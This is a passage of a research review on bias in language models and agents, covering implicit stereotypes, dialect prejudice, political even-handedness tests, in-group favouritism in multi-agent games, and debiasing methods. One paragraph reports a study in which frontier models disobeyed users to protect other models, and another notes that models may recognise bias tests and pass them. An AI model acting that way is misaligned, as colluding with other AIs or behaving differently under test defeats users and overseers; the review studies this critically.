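Asking a model whether women make bad managers mainly tests whether it can produce the acceptable answer. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 ordinary bias tests. In 98 percent of cases where a question about people gave too little information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly pointed that out.

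They then gave models a list of words and had them attach a group to each. In one answer, GPT-4 labelled five of seven humanities subjects "girl" and five of seven sciences "boy". Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper, explain the score, which adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

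A score of 0 means no association, 1 means a complete stereotype and −1 means its reverse. On one list, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which scores 1. Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models and more than 33,000 prompts.

A single extreme score is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The instructions require a group for every word, so a model may sort the words by meaning and then assign each set to a group. If it assigned the sets at random, it would score 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the average over many prompts is a better measure. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) ran the same kind of test in medicine 12,000 times and found an average of 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Scores can't vary that much around 0.38 unless some answers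 reversed the stereotype. The models favoured stereotypes on average, but much less consistently than the GPT-4 example suggests.

Associations matter most if they affect decisions, so Bai and colleagues also had models choose between people. GPT-4 overwhelmingly rejects the claim that women are bad at managing people, but when it had to assign Julia and Ben to lead workshops on weddings and management, it tended to give Ben the management one. Decisions were also biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than associations. The bias sometimes favoured a minority, as with gay candidates.

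These pairs are not perfectly matched, because the model first wrote a short profile of each person. If it gave Ben more experience, the profile would give it a reason to choose him. The bias would still come from the model, but a tester could not tell whether it arose when the model wrote the profiles or when it chose between them.

The gap between direct and indirect answers also appears in some later models. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found no bias when it asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, about the task directly. In the word test, the models mostly attached negative words to "transgender" and positive ones to "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. The gap may be smaller in models that reason before answering, since *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such reasoning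 lowers some implicit bias scores.

An even more indirect method leaves the group out altogether. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models short texts in African American English or Standard American English, and never mentioned race. Some of the texts were translations of each other, so that one began "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". The models then judged the writer in invented trials where the text was the only evidence:

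| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction for an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence instead of life, for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The models fail two tests here, because they treat speakers of the two dialects differently and convict most speakers of either dialect without evidence. Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models on Appalachian English and on texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain the results.

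One study compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had preference tuning. When the models were asked directly about African Americans, the favourability of their adjectives rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For adjectives linked to African American English, it hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The experiment used only nine prompts, so it could have missed a modest improvement, but probably not one as large as in the direct answers. The newest model in the study, GPT-4, dates from 2023, so the figures describe older models. Testing responses to dialect remains useful because real applicants rarely state their race but always write in some dialect.

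### Paired prompts about politics

Tests of political even-handedness check for equal treatment of requests rather than of people. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it aims for Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) reported that the publication came out while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

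Each test consists of two prompts from opposite sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt calls for an argument that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare, and the other for an argument that it weakens it. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* reports 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A Claude model grades the answers on even-handedness, how well they acknowledge opposing views, and refusals. Refusals need a separate score because a model that refuses both prompts still treats the two sides equally.

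*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 95 percent for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Llama 4 at 66. An Anthropic model did the grading, which invites suspicion, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt requested. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader treats such answers.

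OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed less political bias in the company's own tests than any of its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Axios also notes that Anthropic admits there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. Outsiders can at least rerun Anthropic's test, because the company published the method in its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

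Plushcap notes in its summary that the test covers only American politics and single exchanges. A model could pass and still drift towards a user's opinions over a long conversation. Equal effort is also the wrong standard when one side's claim is false, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism.

### Ways a good test can go wrong

A model's training data may have included a famous test question, in which case the model may avoid or reproduce the error from memory. A tester can check for this by keeping the wording of the disease problem but changing the numbers, so that programme A saves 200 of the 600 people and programme C leads to 300 deaths. The two programmes are no longer equivalent, so a model that still says they are is repeating a memorised answer.

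A test can be repeatable and still give results that depend on how its prompts are worded. CogBias uses fixed prompts and no randomness, so another laboratory should get the same answers, but differently worded prompts might produce different ones. Hofmann and colleagues used several prompts for this reason.

The two versions of a prompt can also differ in ways the tester did not intend. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise biased conditions from a model's internal activity. It was right more than 99 percent of the time, but it was detecting an extra instruction that only the neutral prompts contained. They rewrote the prompts to give both versions an instruction of the same form, one encouraging the model to rely on a mental shortcut and the other encouraging it to question the shortcut. The classifier was still right at least 93.9 percent of the time. This is better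 evidence, but the two instructions still give opposite advice, so the classifier may be recognising the advice rather than the bias. Huang and colleagues then used these internal patterns to reduce the biases.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Two CVs that are identical except for the name, shown side by side, look like a test of discrimination, and tuning may have trained the model to handle exactly such cases carefully. Recognising the test makes it especially easy to pass when the agent gives up nothing by being fair. Submitting the two CVs in separate sessions, mixed in with ordinary work, is safer.

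Sometimes the standard used to measure bias is doubtful. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models chose items with machine-written descriptions more often than people did. If people chose such items 40 percent of the time and a model chose them 70 percent of the time, the 30-point gap would show that the model differs from people. It would show that the model is wrong only if the people judged the items well. Human choices are a reasonable standard for what people like, but a bad one for the disease problem, where a model that matched the human average would reproduce the framing effect in full.

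Finally, many tests examine one agent answering one question. The stereotypes in Wu and colleagues' hiring game developed over many rounds of feedback, and the letter-choosing agents showed their preference only after a few games together. To catch such effects, a tester has to run whole groups for long periods and repeat the run many times. Agents that influence one another are not independent, so a run with 100 agents counts as one observation. If 9 out of 10 separate runs end with the same group on top, chance is an unlikely cause, because it would produce a result at least that uneven only about 2 percent of the time.

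### A public register of biases

Companies now choose their own tests and which results to publish. Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a public registry in which independent auditors would record each model's biases, using a shared set of indirect tests. The tests would have version numbers, so that people could compare models and see whether each generation improves. They would cover many kinds of bias, including little-discussed ones such as judging character from faces.

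Auditors would also need more access than they have now. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want companies to provide copies of a model from successive stages of training, keep old models available and disclose their data sources. Comparing copies from before and after tuning would help settle the dispute over where human biases enter.

They think a registry without consequences would be a mere academic exercise, and borrow four kinds of consequence from other industries:

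| Industry | Existing rule | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Home appliances | Efficiency standards tighten step by step | New models may not be more biased than earlier ones |
| Medicines | Side effects can restrict who may use a drug | Highly biased models stay out of high-stakes work |
| Cars | Makers pay a tax on inefficient cars | Developers pay according to a model's bias and its sales or usage |
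| Construction | Suppliers and builders share liability | Developers and users share liability for biased decisions |

Once bias tests are public, developers can train models to pass them without making the models fairer in general. Auditors could keep some questions secret, but then outsiders could not check their quality. A regular supply of new questions would help with both problems if someone paid for it.

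The rule against growing bias also needs a margin for error. If two successive models are equally biased, the newer one will score worse about half the time by chance. Testing 20 unbiased models for 30 biases at the 5 percent level would also produce about 30 false alarms. That many would be tolerable in a research database but not as a basis for taxes.

A tax also requires a single number, so somebody would have to decide how much weight to give political bias relative to racial bias. Publishing separate scores would avoid that choice and let a hospital and a newspaper each look at the biases that matter to them. But the scores would describe only the model, not the agent built from it, so a hospital would still have to test its finished agent on its own cases.

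Marin-Llobet and colleagues warn against over-regulation, do not expect any simple method to remove bias entirely, and admit that their proposals may prove "laughably inadequate".

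## Whether language-model agents favour their own group

Researchers have looked for in-group favouritism by having language models finish sentences, divide points, answer exam questions and choose between products. Nearly all of these tests found some, but the amount depended heavily on the method. The cause is often unclear. An agent may side with its group because of the group's label, because the members have treated it well, or because their writing resembles its own.

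### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had each of 77 models write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". Another program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could continue the phrase without added context, 52 were more positive about "we" and 50 were more negative about "they".

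Hu and colleagues express the effects as odds. If 40 percent of a model's "They are" sentences are positive, multiplying the odds by 1.93 means that about 56 percent of its "We are" sentences are. They used the same measure on human writing from the web and on real conversations between people and chatbots:

| Who wrote the sentences | Odds of a positive sentence, "we" relative to "they" | Odds of a negative sentence, "they" relative to "we" |
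|---|---|---|
| People, in text used for pretraining | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| The 56 models | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

Most of the 56 models showed about as much in-group favouritism as the human text. In the conversations, users were more hostile towards other groups than the chatbots were.

Hu and colleagues gave three older model families extra training on social media posts by American Republicans and Democrats, because pretraining new models on text without group bias would have cost too much. The odds in favour of "we" rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the odds against "they" from 1.83 to 6.50. For the smallest of these models, they also tried removing sentences that were positive about "us" or negative about "them" from the posts before training. Removing half of these sentences made little difference. Removing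 all of both kinds reduced the biases to roughly the original model's level or below.

This is good evidence that training text can create this pattern and that filtering can prevent it. But the filter removed almost the same kind of sentence that the test later counted, so it may not prevent other forms of favouritism. The test also measures how a model words its sentences, not how it treats people. On the web, "We are" often introduces a company's or club's description of itself, so a model that completes the phrase in positive terms may only have learned what such descriptions usually say. All the models date from early 2024 or before, and those with preference tuning generally favoured their own group less than those without it.

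### When giving costs something

Having agents divide points is a more direct test of how they treat each group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran about 4,400 small societies of agents on fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. A society usually had eight agents with code names, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log recorded what the agent gave, what it received and which group everyone belonged to.

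Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with one condition changed at a time, such as whether it could see its log or the group labels. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave its own group's candidate minus the points it gave the other, so a split of 8 to 2 in favour of its own group scores 6.

Tajfel's schoolboys could not keep any of the money they divided. According to Chen, published minimal-group studies of language models have the same feature, which means that favouritism never costs the agent anything. Chen therefore compared this free version with one in which the agent could keep points for itself. Across the twelve OpenAI models that had a sizeable label effect in the free version, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. The results varied widely between models:

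| Model | Effect of the label when giving is free | Effect of the label when giving costs points | Further effect of ten rounds of history when giving costs points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.0 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
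| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The free version's results are also sensitive to changes in the prompt. Deleting the sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, and letting agents keep points cut it to zero. Writing "team" instead of "group" raised the label effect in GPT-5.4 to the maximum of ten points. Chen concludes that a free split encourages a model to act out its group membership.

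Part of the fall from 6 to 2, however, arises because agents had fewer points to divide. Those without a log kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points on average, depending on the model. In one variant they kept about four and had a label effect of about 2.6. If they would have split the points evenly without labels, they gave about 4.3 points to their own group and 1.7 to the other, so their own group got 72 percent of what they gave away, compared with 80 percent in a free split of 8 to 2. The outsider loses fewer points when agents can keep points for themselves, but the agents' preference between the two candidates may have weakened much less than the label effect did.

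### What the agents had seen

When agents had to give up their own points to give to others, the record of earlier rounds affected favouritism more than the group label did. Ten rounds of history increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and in 11 of them by about 3.5 to 8 points. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nearly all ten points to the member of its own group. The effect grew with the number of rounds, though Luna was already close to its maximum after two. It also extended to newcomers who had a group label but had never played with anyone.

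The smaller models' results are less reliable. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect of history disappeared in GPT-4.1 mini and fell from 2.5 points to 0.6 in GPT-4o. The effect stayed above 2 points under every wording in nine stronger models, and Chen makes the full claim only for those nine.

To find out what agents take from their history, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. In the partisan script, each group favoured itself. In the even script, everyone split the points equally. In the reversed script, the agent's own group favoured the other group. A fourth script was partisan overall, but the own-group candidate had been stingy to the agent and the outsider generous. Chen hid the labels for these decisions, but the agents could recognise both candidates from the log. Negative scores mean that the outsider got more:

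| Model | Partisan script | Even script | Reversed script | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.8 | 0.3 | −8.7 | −8.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All 18 models favoured the other group after the reversed script. This is hard to explain as loyalty or as memory of psychology papers about minimal groups, because neither would lead an agent to favour outsiders.

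Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, appear impartial until they are given a partisan history. In the live games, Astra split the points 5 to 5 in 590 of 592 replies. Every agent in its society ran on the same model and opened with an even split, so none encountered a partisan history. When given a scripted one, Astra favoured its own group about as strongly as GPT-4.1 mini. A company that tested Astra only among copies of itself would find no favouritism, but the agent could still show it after joining a system whose other members already favoured their own groups.

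Claude Opus 5.5 largely resisted favouring its own group, which Chen suggests reflects a built-in reluctance to do so. It is not neutral, though, because it copied its group when the group favoured outsiders.

Chen calls the common mechanism conformity to observed behaviour. The live logs, at least, are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that agents return favours. A log of about thirty entries covers the agent's ten decisions and roughly twenty gifts it received, so the agent knows only how the others treated it. In a partisan society, its own group has treated it better. An agent that only returned favours would therefore favour its group without being prejudiced.

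Two results suggest that repayment is not the whole explanation. When the log showed only the agent's own past decisions, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favoured their group by at least 4.5 points, although they had no record of kindness to repay. Agents also favoured newcomers from their own group, who had never given them anything. This is the clearest favouritism in the study, because the newcomers differed only in their group label. Astra, by contrast, scored 0.2 after seeing only its own past decisions and 5.0 after seeing only the others', which fits repayment as well as it fits conformity.

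Each condition had only four to eight societies, and each society counts as one observation. That is enough to detect the largest effects but not to rank the models precisely. Chen repeated only six tests on the Claude models. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other laboratories have had little time to check it.

### Do agents become attached to their group?

Agents can also appear to favour their own group because they remember individuals. When Chen hid the labels and gave the two candidates new code names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. With the labels visible, new names made little or no difference. Earlier studies that found favouritism after hiding only the labels may therefore have measured how well agents remember names.

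Chen also had agents imagine, through an invented continuation of their log, that they had moved to another group. The agents then chose between two strangers, one from each group. On 14 of 15 models, they favoured the new group. Most agents on GPT-5.6 Terra, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 still said they preferred the old group, even though their points favoured the new one. A questionnaire alone would therefore have given the wrong impression of whom they would help.

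Few agents accepted when Chen made 2,304 real offers to change groups at no cost, even though some were in a poor group and could have joined a rich one. No agents accepted on eight models, and at most 10 percent did on six others. Their refusals may not show loyalty to the group, because they mostly explained that other members had supported them in the past. When the richest other group invited them, every GPT-4o mini agent and 93 percent of GPT-4o agents left, but hardly any did on several stronger models.

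In another continuation, two members of the agent's own group persecuted it for five rounds while the rest went along. When Chen then offered a way out for three of the agent's ten points, 92 to 100 percent of agents on 14 models paid to leave. Among agents that had not suffered persecution, nobody paid on 13 models. Chen also tried different ways of repairing the damage and measured favouritism towards the group 15 rounds after the persecution. These are the scores for Terra:

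| What happened after the persecution | Later favouritism towards the group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The persecutors apologised | 6.1 |
| The persecutors returned the points | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group publicly reprimanded them | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of 15 models. Chen predicted this from conformity, because a reprimand shows what the group approves of. But a reprimand also gives the victim reason to expect better treatment from most members in future, so an agent that expects to get back what it gives might respond the same way.

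Chen predicted that agents would become more generous to the whole group after one member won a tournament and shared the prize, but the agents treated the other members as before. Chen's explanation is that a single act changes one agent's reputation, but a norm requires repeated behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but Chen offered it only after seeing the result.

### Wrong answers from the right group

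Groups can also influence what an agent believes. In psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiment, people judged the length of lines after several actors all gave the same wrong answer, and went along with it about 32 percent of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted the experiment for twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A model answered a question after reading the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The questions ranged from comparing lines to university-level science.

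Without labels, the models gave up their own answer and adopted the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time. Group labels changed this figure:

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

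The arbitrary colours come closest to a minimal-group test. They made the models only slightly more likely to follow their own group but much less likely to follow the other group. People react more strongly in both directions. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which conformity rose to 58 percent with the participant's own group and fell to 8 percent with another group.

Distrusting the other group helped the models here, because the majority was always wrong. The same distrust would make an agent reject a correct answer from outsiders. The experiment did not test a correct majority of outsiders, but it did include a single participant who gave the right answer. In Asch's experiments, one such ally reduced conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent. For the models, an ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's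 group and the ally to the other group, average conformity rose from 16.7 to 21.4 percent. An agent that corrects a mistake in another company's team of agents could therefore make that team more likely to accept the mistake.

These models answered without reasoning first. When Soffer and colleagues asked for reasoning, conformity without labels halved to 6.7 percent, and most of the group effects became too small to distinguish from chance. The colours still had a small effect. Conformity was 8.0 percent with the models' own group and 4.8 percent with the other.

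Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found larger effects in agents that play a character. Each agent received a persona, such as a 35-year-old software engineer, and then read answers from two others, one with a similar persona and one with a different persona. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the agents gave these shares of correct answers when the two personas differed most in similarity:

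| Model | Both others wrong | Only the dissimilar one right | Only the similar one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made almost no use of a correct answer from the agent with a dissimilar persona. When the other two agents' personas were about equally similar to its own, GPT-4o did almost equally well whichever agent was right. Hiding the other agents' personas largely removed the bias. Across 57 school and university subjects, GPT-4o sided with similar agents more often in those where it had less knowledge.

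Groups based on similar personas aren't arbitrary, however. In one of Lei and colleagues' sample prompts, the software engineer hears from a data scientist who thinks analytically and an artist who prefers intuition. On a physics question, anyone might reasonably trust the data scientist over the artist. If an artist preferred another artist's answer to that question, it would be much better evidence of favouritism. The models were also playing a role, and a convincing portrayal of a person may include trusting people like oneself, though the wrong answers would be just as harmful.

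The bias was smaller when the agents got input from only one other agent. GPT-4o accepted a wrong MMLU-Pro answer 38.3 percent of the time when it came from a similar agent and 30.8 percent when it came from a dissimilar one.

### Other machines and people

Language-model agents increasingly deal with both machines and people, so they could come to treat the two as separate groups. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested this with 64 agents in two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, much as Tajfel's schoolboys did. The choices shifted towards the agent's own group in all three versions of the task when both groups consisted of agents, but the shift disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was entirely human.

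Wang and colleagues think that models absorb the group bias from human text but also learn a norm of consideration for humans that limits it. The experiment is good evidence that the description matters, but it does not show why. Developers train assistants to be helpful to people, so mentioning humans may simply make them behave more carefully. The allocating agents also had nothing at stake. A harder test would have them compete with a human group for something the agents needed.

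Soffer and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. A human majority influenced the models about as much as an unlabelled one, so the models did not discount people as they discounted the other colour. But a majority of AI systems had more influence than either. A person who disagrees with several AI agents could therefore be at a disadvantage even if the model does not discount people's views. Soffer and colleagues note that models may treat unlabelled participants as human, which would explain why the human label changed so little.

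*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, from the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports a more worrying kind of partiality. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes disobeyed their users to protect another model, though nobody had told them to protect it. They knew only about their past dealings with the other model. They protected it even when it had been uncooperative, and did so more often when it had cooperated, in up to 99 percent of cases.

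The behaviour is a safety problem whatever its cause, because an agent that protects other agents is a poor supervisor of them. It is in-group favouritism only if the same models would do less for others. A model that took equal risks to save a human colleague's job, or to save an ordinary program from deletion, would be protective in general rather than partial to machines. Protection increased with cooperation, which suggests that past treatment matters here too, as it did in Chen's societies, but past treatment cannot explain why models protected uncooperative ones.

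### A preference for machine-written text

An agent can favour machines without knowing that it is dealing with one. Laurito and colleagues had models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. In each pair, a person had written one description and a language model the other. Human judges made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The figures show how often each chose the item with the machine-written description:

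| Item | GPT-4's text, human judges | GPT-4's text, models | GPT-3.5's text, human judges | GPT-3.5's text, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models' preference may be stronger than these figures suggest. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, but some models often chose whatever came first. Suppose a model picks the first item 80 percent of the time regardless of content and, in the remaining 20 percent, picks the machine-written one nine times out of ten. Its measured preference is only

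0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

The most obvious objection is that the models may have written better descriptions. The human judges also preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts, so Laurito and colleagues called the result for papers inconclusive in an earlier version of the study. The product results are harder to explain this way, because people clearly preferred the human descriptions. Models might still be better at spotting a good product, though Laurito and colleagues think this unlikely. There were only 13 human judges, six for each kind of item, so the human percentages are rough.

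In the earlier version, GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions 88 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose them 89 percent of the time and a model from the French company Mistral 95 percent. A very small Qwen model had almost no preference, at 53 percent. If GPT-4 recognised and favoured its own style, it should have chosen its descriptions more often than the other models did. The results better fit a general preference for machine-written prose, or for some quality that larger models detect. Laurito and colleagues also suggest that machine prose may be preferred partly because it lacks signs of the writer's class or background, in which case the preference would come partly from ordinary social bias.

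Hiring may be different, because models that screen job applications tend to prefer CVs they wrote themselves, even over CVs of similar quality by other models. This suggests that a model's own style can matter too. Suppose a screening model picks one applicant to interview from each of 100 equally qualified pairs, and only one applicant in each pair has a machine-written CV. If the model picks that applicant 70 percent of the time, applicants who used a model get 70 interviews and the others get 30. Laurito and colleagues warn that people may have to pay for access to a good model to avoid this disadvantage. Removing names and group labels from CVs would not help, because the applicants need not belong to any group that the screening model could identify.

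### Identity, conformity or familiar style

Conformity explains Chen's scripted results well, but it can't explain favouritism in an agent that has seen no behaviour to conform to. Soffer and colleagues' models had no history with blue or green participants. Most of Chen's models also gave their own group about two points more when they had no log and giving left them with less. The models must have learned what a group label implies, most likely from human writing, where members of a team usually help one another. A model can act on that expectation without being attached to its team.

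Chen's reversed script is good evidence against the idea that agents merely recite what they have read about minimal groups, but only for favouritism based on history. The effect of a bare label could still be recitation. A weak version of the identity explanation, in which the label cues a familiar role, is therefore still possible. The stronger version, in which agents form a lasting bond with their group, fits badly with how readily they changed their allocation of points when given a new label.

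Familiar style cannot explain the effect of arbitrary colours, because only the label changed. It better explains Laurito and colleagues' results, where the models saw no labels and had no history with the writers. Identity could still have played a part if the models recognised machine authorship and favoured it, but Laurito and colleagues did not test whether the models could recognise it.

An experiment could separate the effect of writing style from that of stated authorship. A model would rewrite half of a set of human product descriptions in its own style without changing the facts, and the researcher would randomly label each description as written by a person or a machine. The choosing agent's selections would then show whether it responded to the wording or the label. Adding each seller's past record would show whether a human seller with satisfied customers could overcome either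 preference, as the generous outsider did with most of Chen's models.

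## Which remedies reduce bias, and whether the effect carries over

The right remedy for a bias depends on its cause. Hiding group labels may stop an agent from favouring a label, but it won't stop the agent from favouring prose that resembles its own. Developers can intervene during training, inside the trained network, in the prompt, or in the procedure around the model. Song and colleagues warn that even when a remedy works in one context, the bias often returns in another. Agents in use will encounter biases, tasks and wordings that their developers did not prepare for, so a remedy is much more useful if its effect carries over to them.

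### Training a model to ignore a hint

Filtering biased sentences out of the training text, as Hu and colleagues did, requires someone to recognise those sentences first. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried a method that needs neither a list of biased sentences nor a set of correct answers. They asked the model a question and kept its reasoning and answer. Then they added a hint to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B, and trained the model to respond as it did without the hint.

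The hint points to an answer chosen at random, so it is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, which would reverse the bias instead of removing it.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on this one kind of hint and tested it on new sets of questions, with the same hint and with eight other influences. For most of them, the score is how often the model picks a particular wrong answer under the influence, minus how often it picks that answer anyway. For "Are you sure?" and for the order of two texts, it is how often the model changes its answer. A control version had the same amount of extra training, but on its own answers to plain questions:

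| Influence on the answer | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact points to an answer | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Black square marks the right answer in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
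| Good bets always win in the examples, then one loses | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Model must explain a wrong answer already attributed to it | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two texts to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight influences not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The bias used in training fell by 86 percent and the other eight by an average of 37 percent. The effect did carry over, though the control suggests that about 5 of the 16 points came from extra training of any kind. Chua and colleagues trained on many paraphrases of the hint, and when they used only one, the other biases fell by 20 percent instead of 37.

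The effect of order hardly changed. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the model had learned to ignore misleading text, and changing the order adds no such text. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the figures may differ for current ones.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. If it assumes that a surgeon is a man whether or not it gets a hint, this training will preserve the assumption. A hint can also be good evidence. A doctor who suggests a diagnosis has usually examined the patient, and a model that ignores every suggestion would lose that information.

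### Copying an ideal reasoner

When a computer can calculate the right answer, developers can train a model on that answer instead. Qiu and colleagues train language models on the answers of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, a program that revises its probabilities exactly as probability theory requires.

Suppose an assistant that books trains wants to know whether a new user cares more about price or speed, and starts at 50 percent for each. Price-minded travellers choose the cheaper train 80 percent of the time, and speed-minded ones choose it 30 percent of the time. After the user chooses the cheaper train once, the probability that he is price-minded is

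0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%

and after a second such choice it is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.09), or about 88 percent. A model trained on many such sequences can learn how far one observation should move an estimate. It would learn less about this from examples that contained only the user's true preference, because those leave out how uncertain the assistant should have been at each point.

Qiu and colleagues report that models trained this way also improved on other tasks. But the method requires someone to write down the probabilities, which is rarely possible for real decisions, and if the 80 and 30 percent are wrong, the model learns to update wrongly. The method also doesn't correct favouritism, because probability theory doesn't determine whose interests count.

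### Steering a network from the inside

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. A network processes text in stages called layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers. Huang and colleagues, who built the CogBias benchmark, looked for a pattern in these numbers that accompanies biased reasoning. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model the same task twice, once with advice to trust a mental shortcut and once with advice to question it.
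2. Record the numbers at one layer each time, and average them over many tasks.
3. Subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction.
4. While the model answers new questions, subtract a multiple of that direction from its numbers.

If each list had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) after the advice to trust the shortcut and (1, 1) after the advice to question it. The direction would then be (1, 0). Steering at a strength of 1.5 would change (2.5, 4) to (1, 4), reducing the first number, which is associated with the shortcut, and leaving the second unchanged.

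Huang and colleagues report that steering reduced bias by 26 to 32 percent in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They also report that Llama kept almost all its ability on 25 other benchmarks. But they used different steering strengths for these two results. In the table, the bias score runs from 0 to 1:

| Bias family | Model | Strength for the main bias result | Strength for the ability tests | Fall in bias score at the ability-test strength | Change in accuracy |
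|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Llama | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | +0.1 points |
| Judgment | Qwen | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.14 | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | Llama | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | +0.3 points |
| Information processing | Qwen | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.13 | −10.8 points |
| Social | Llama | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.9 points |
| Social | Qwen | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 | −0.3 points |
| Response | Llama | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.0 points |
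| Response | Qwen | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.1 points |

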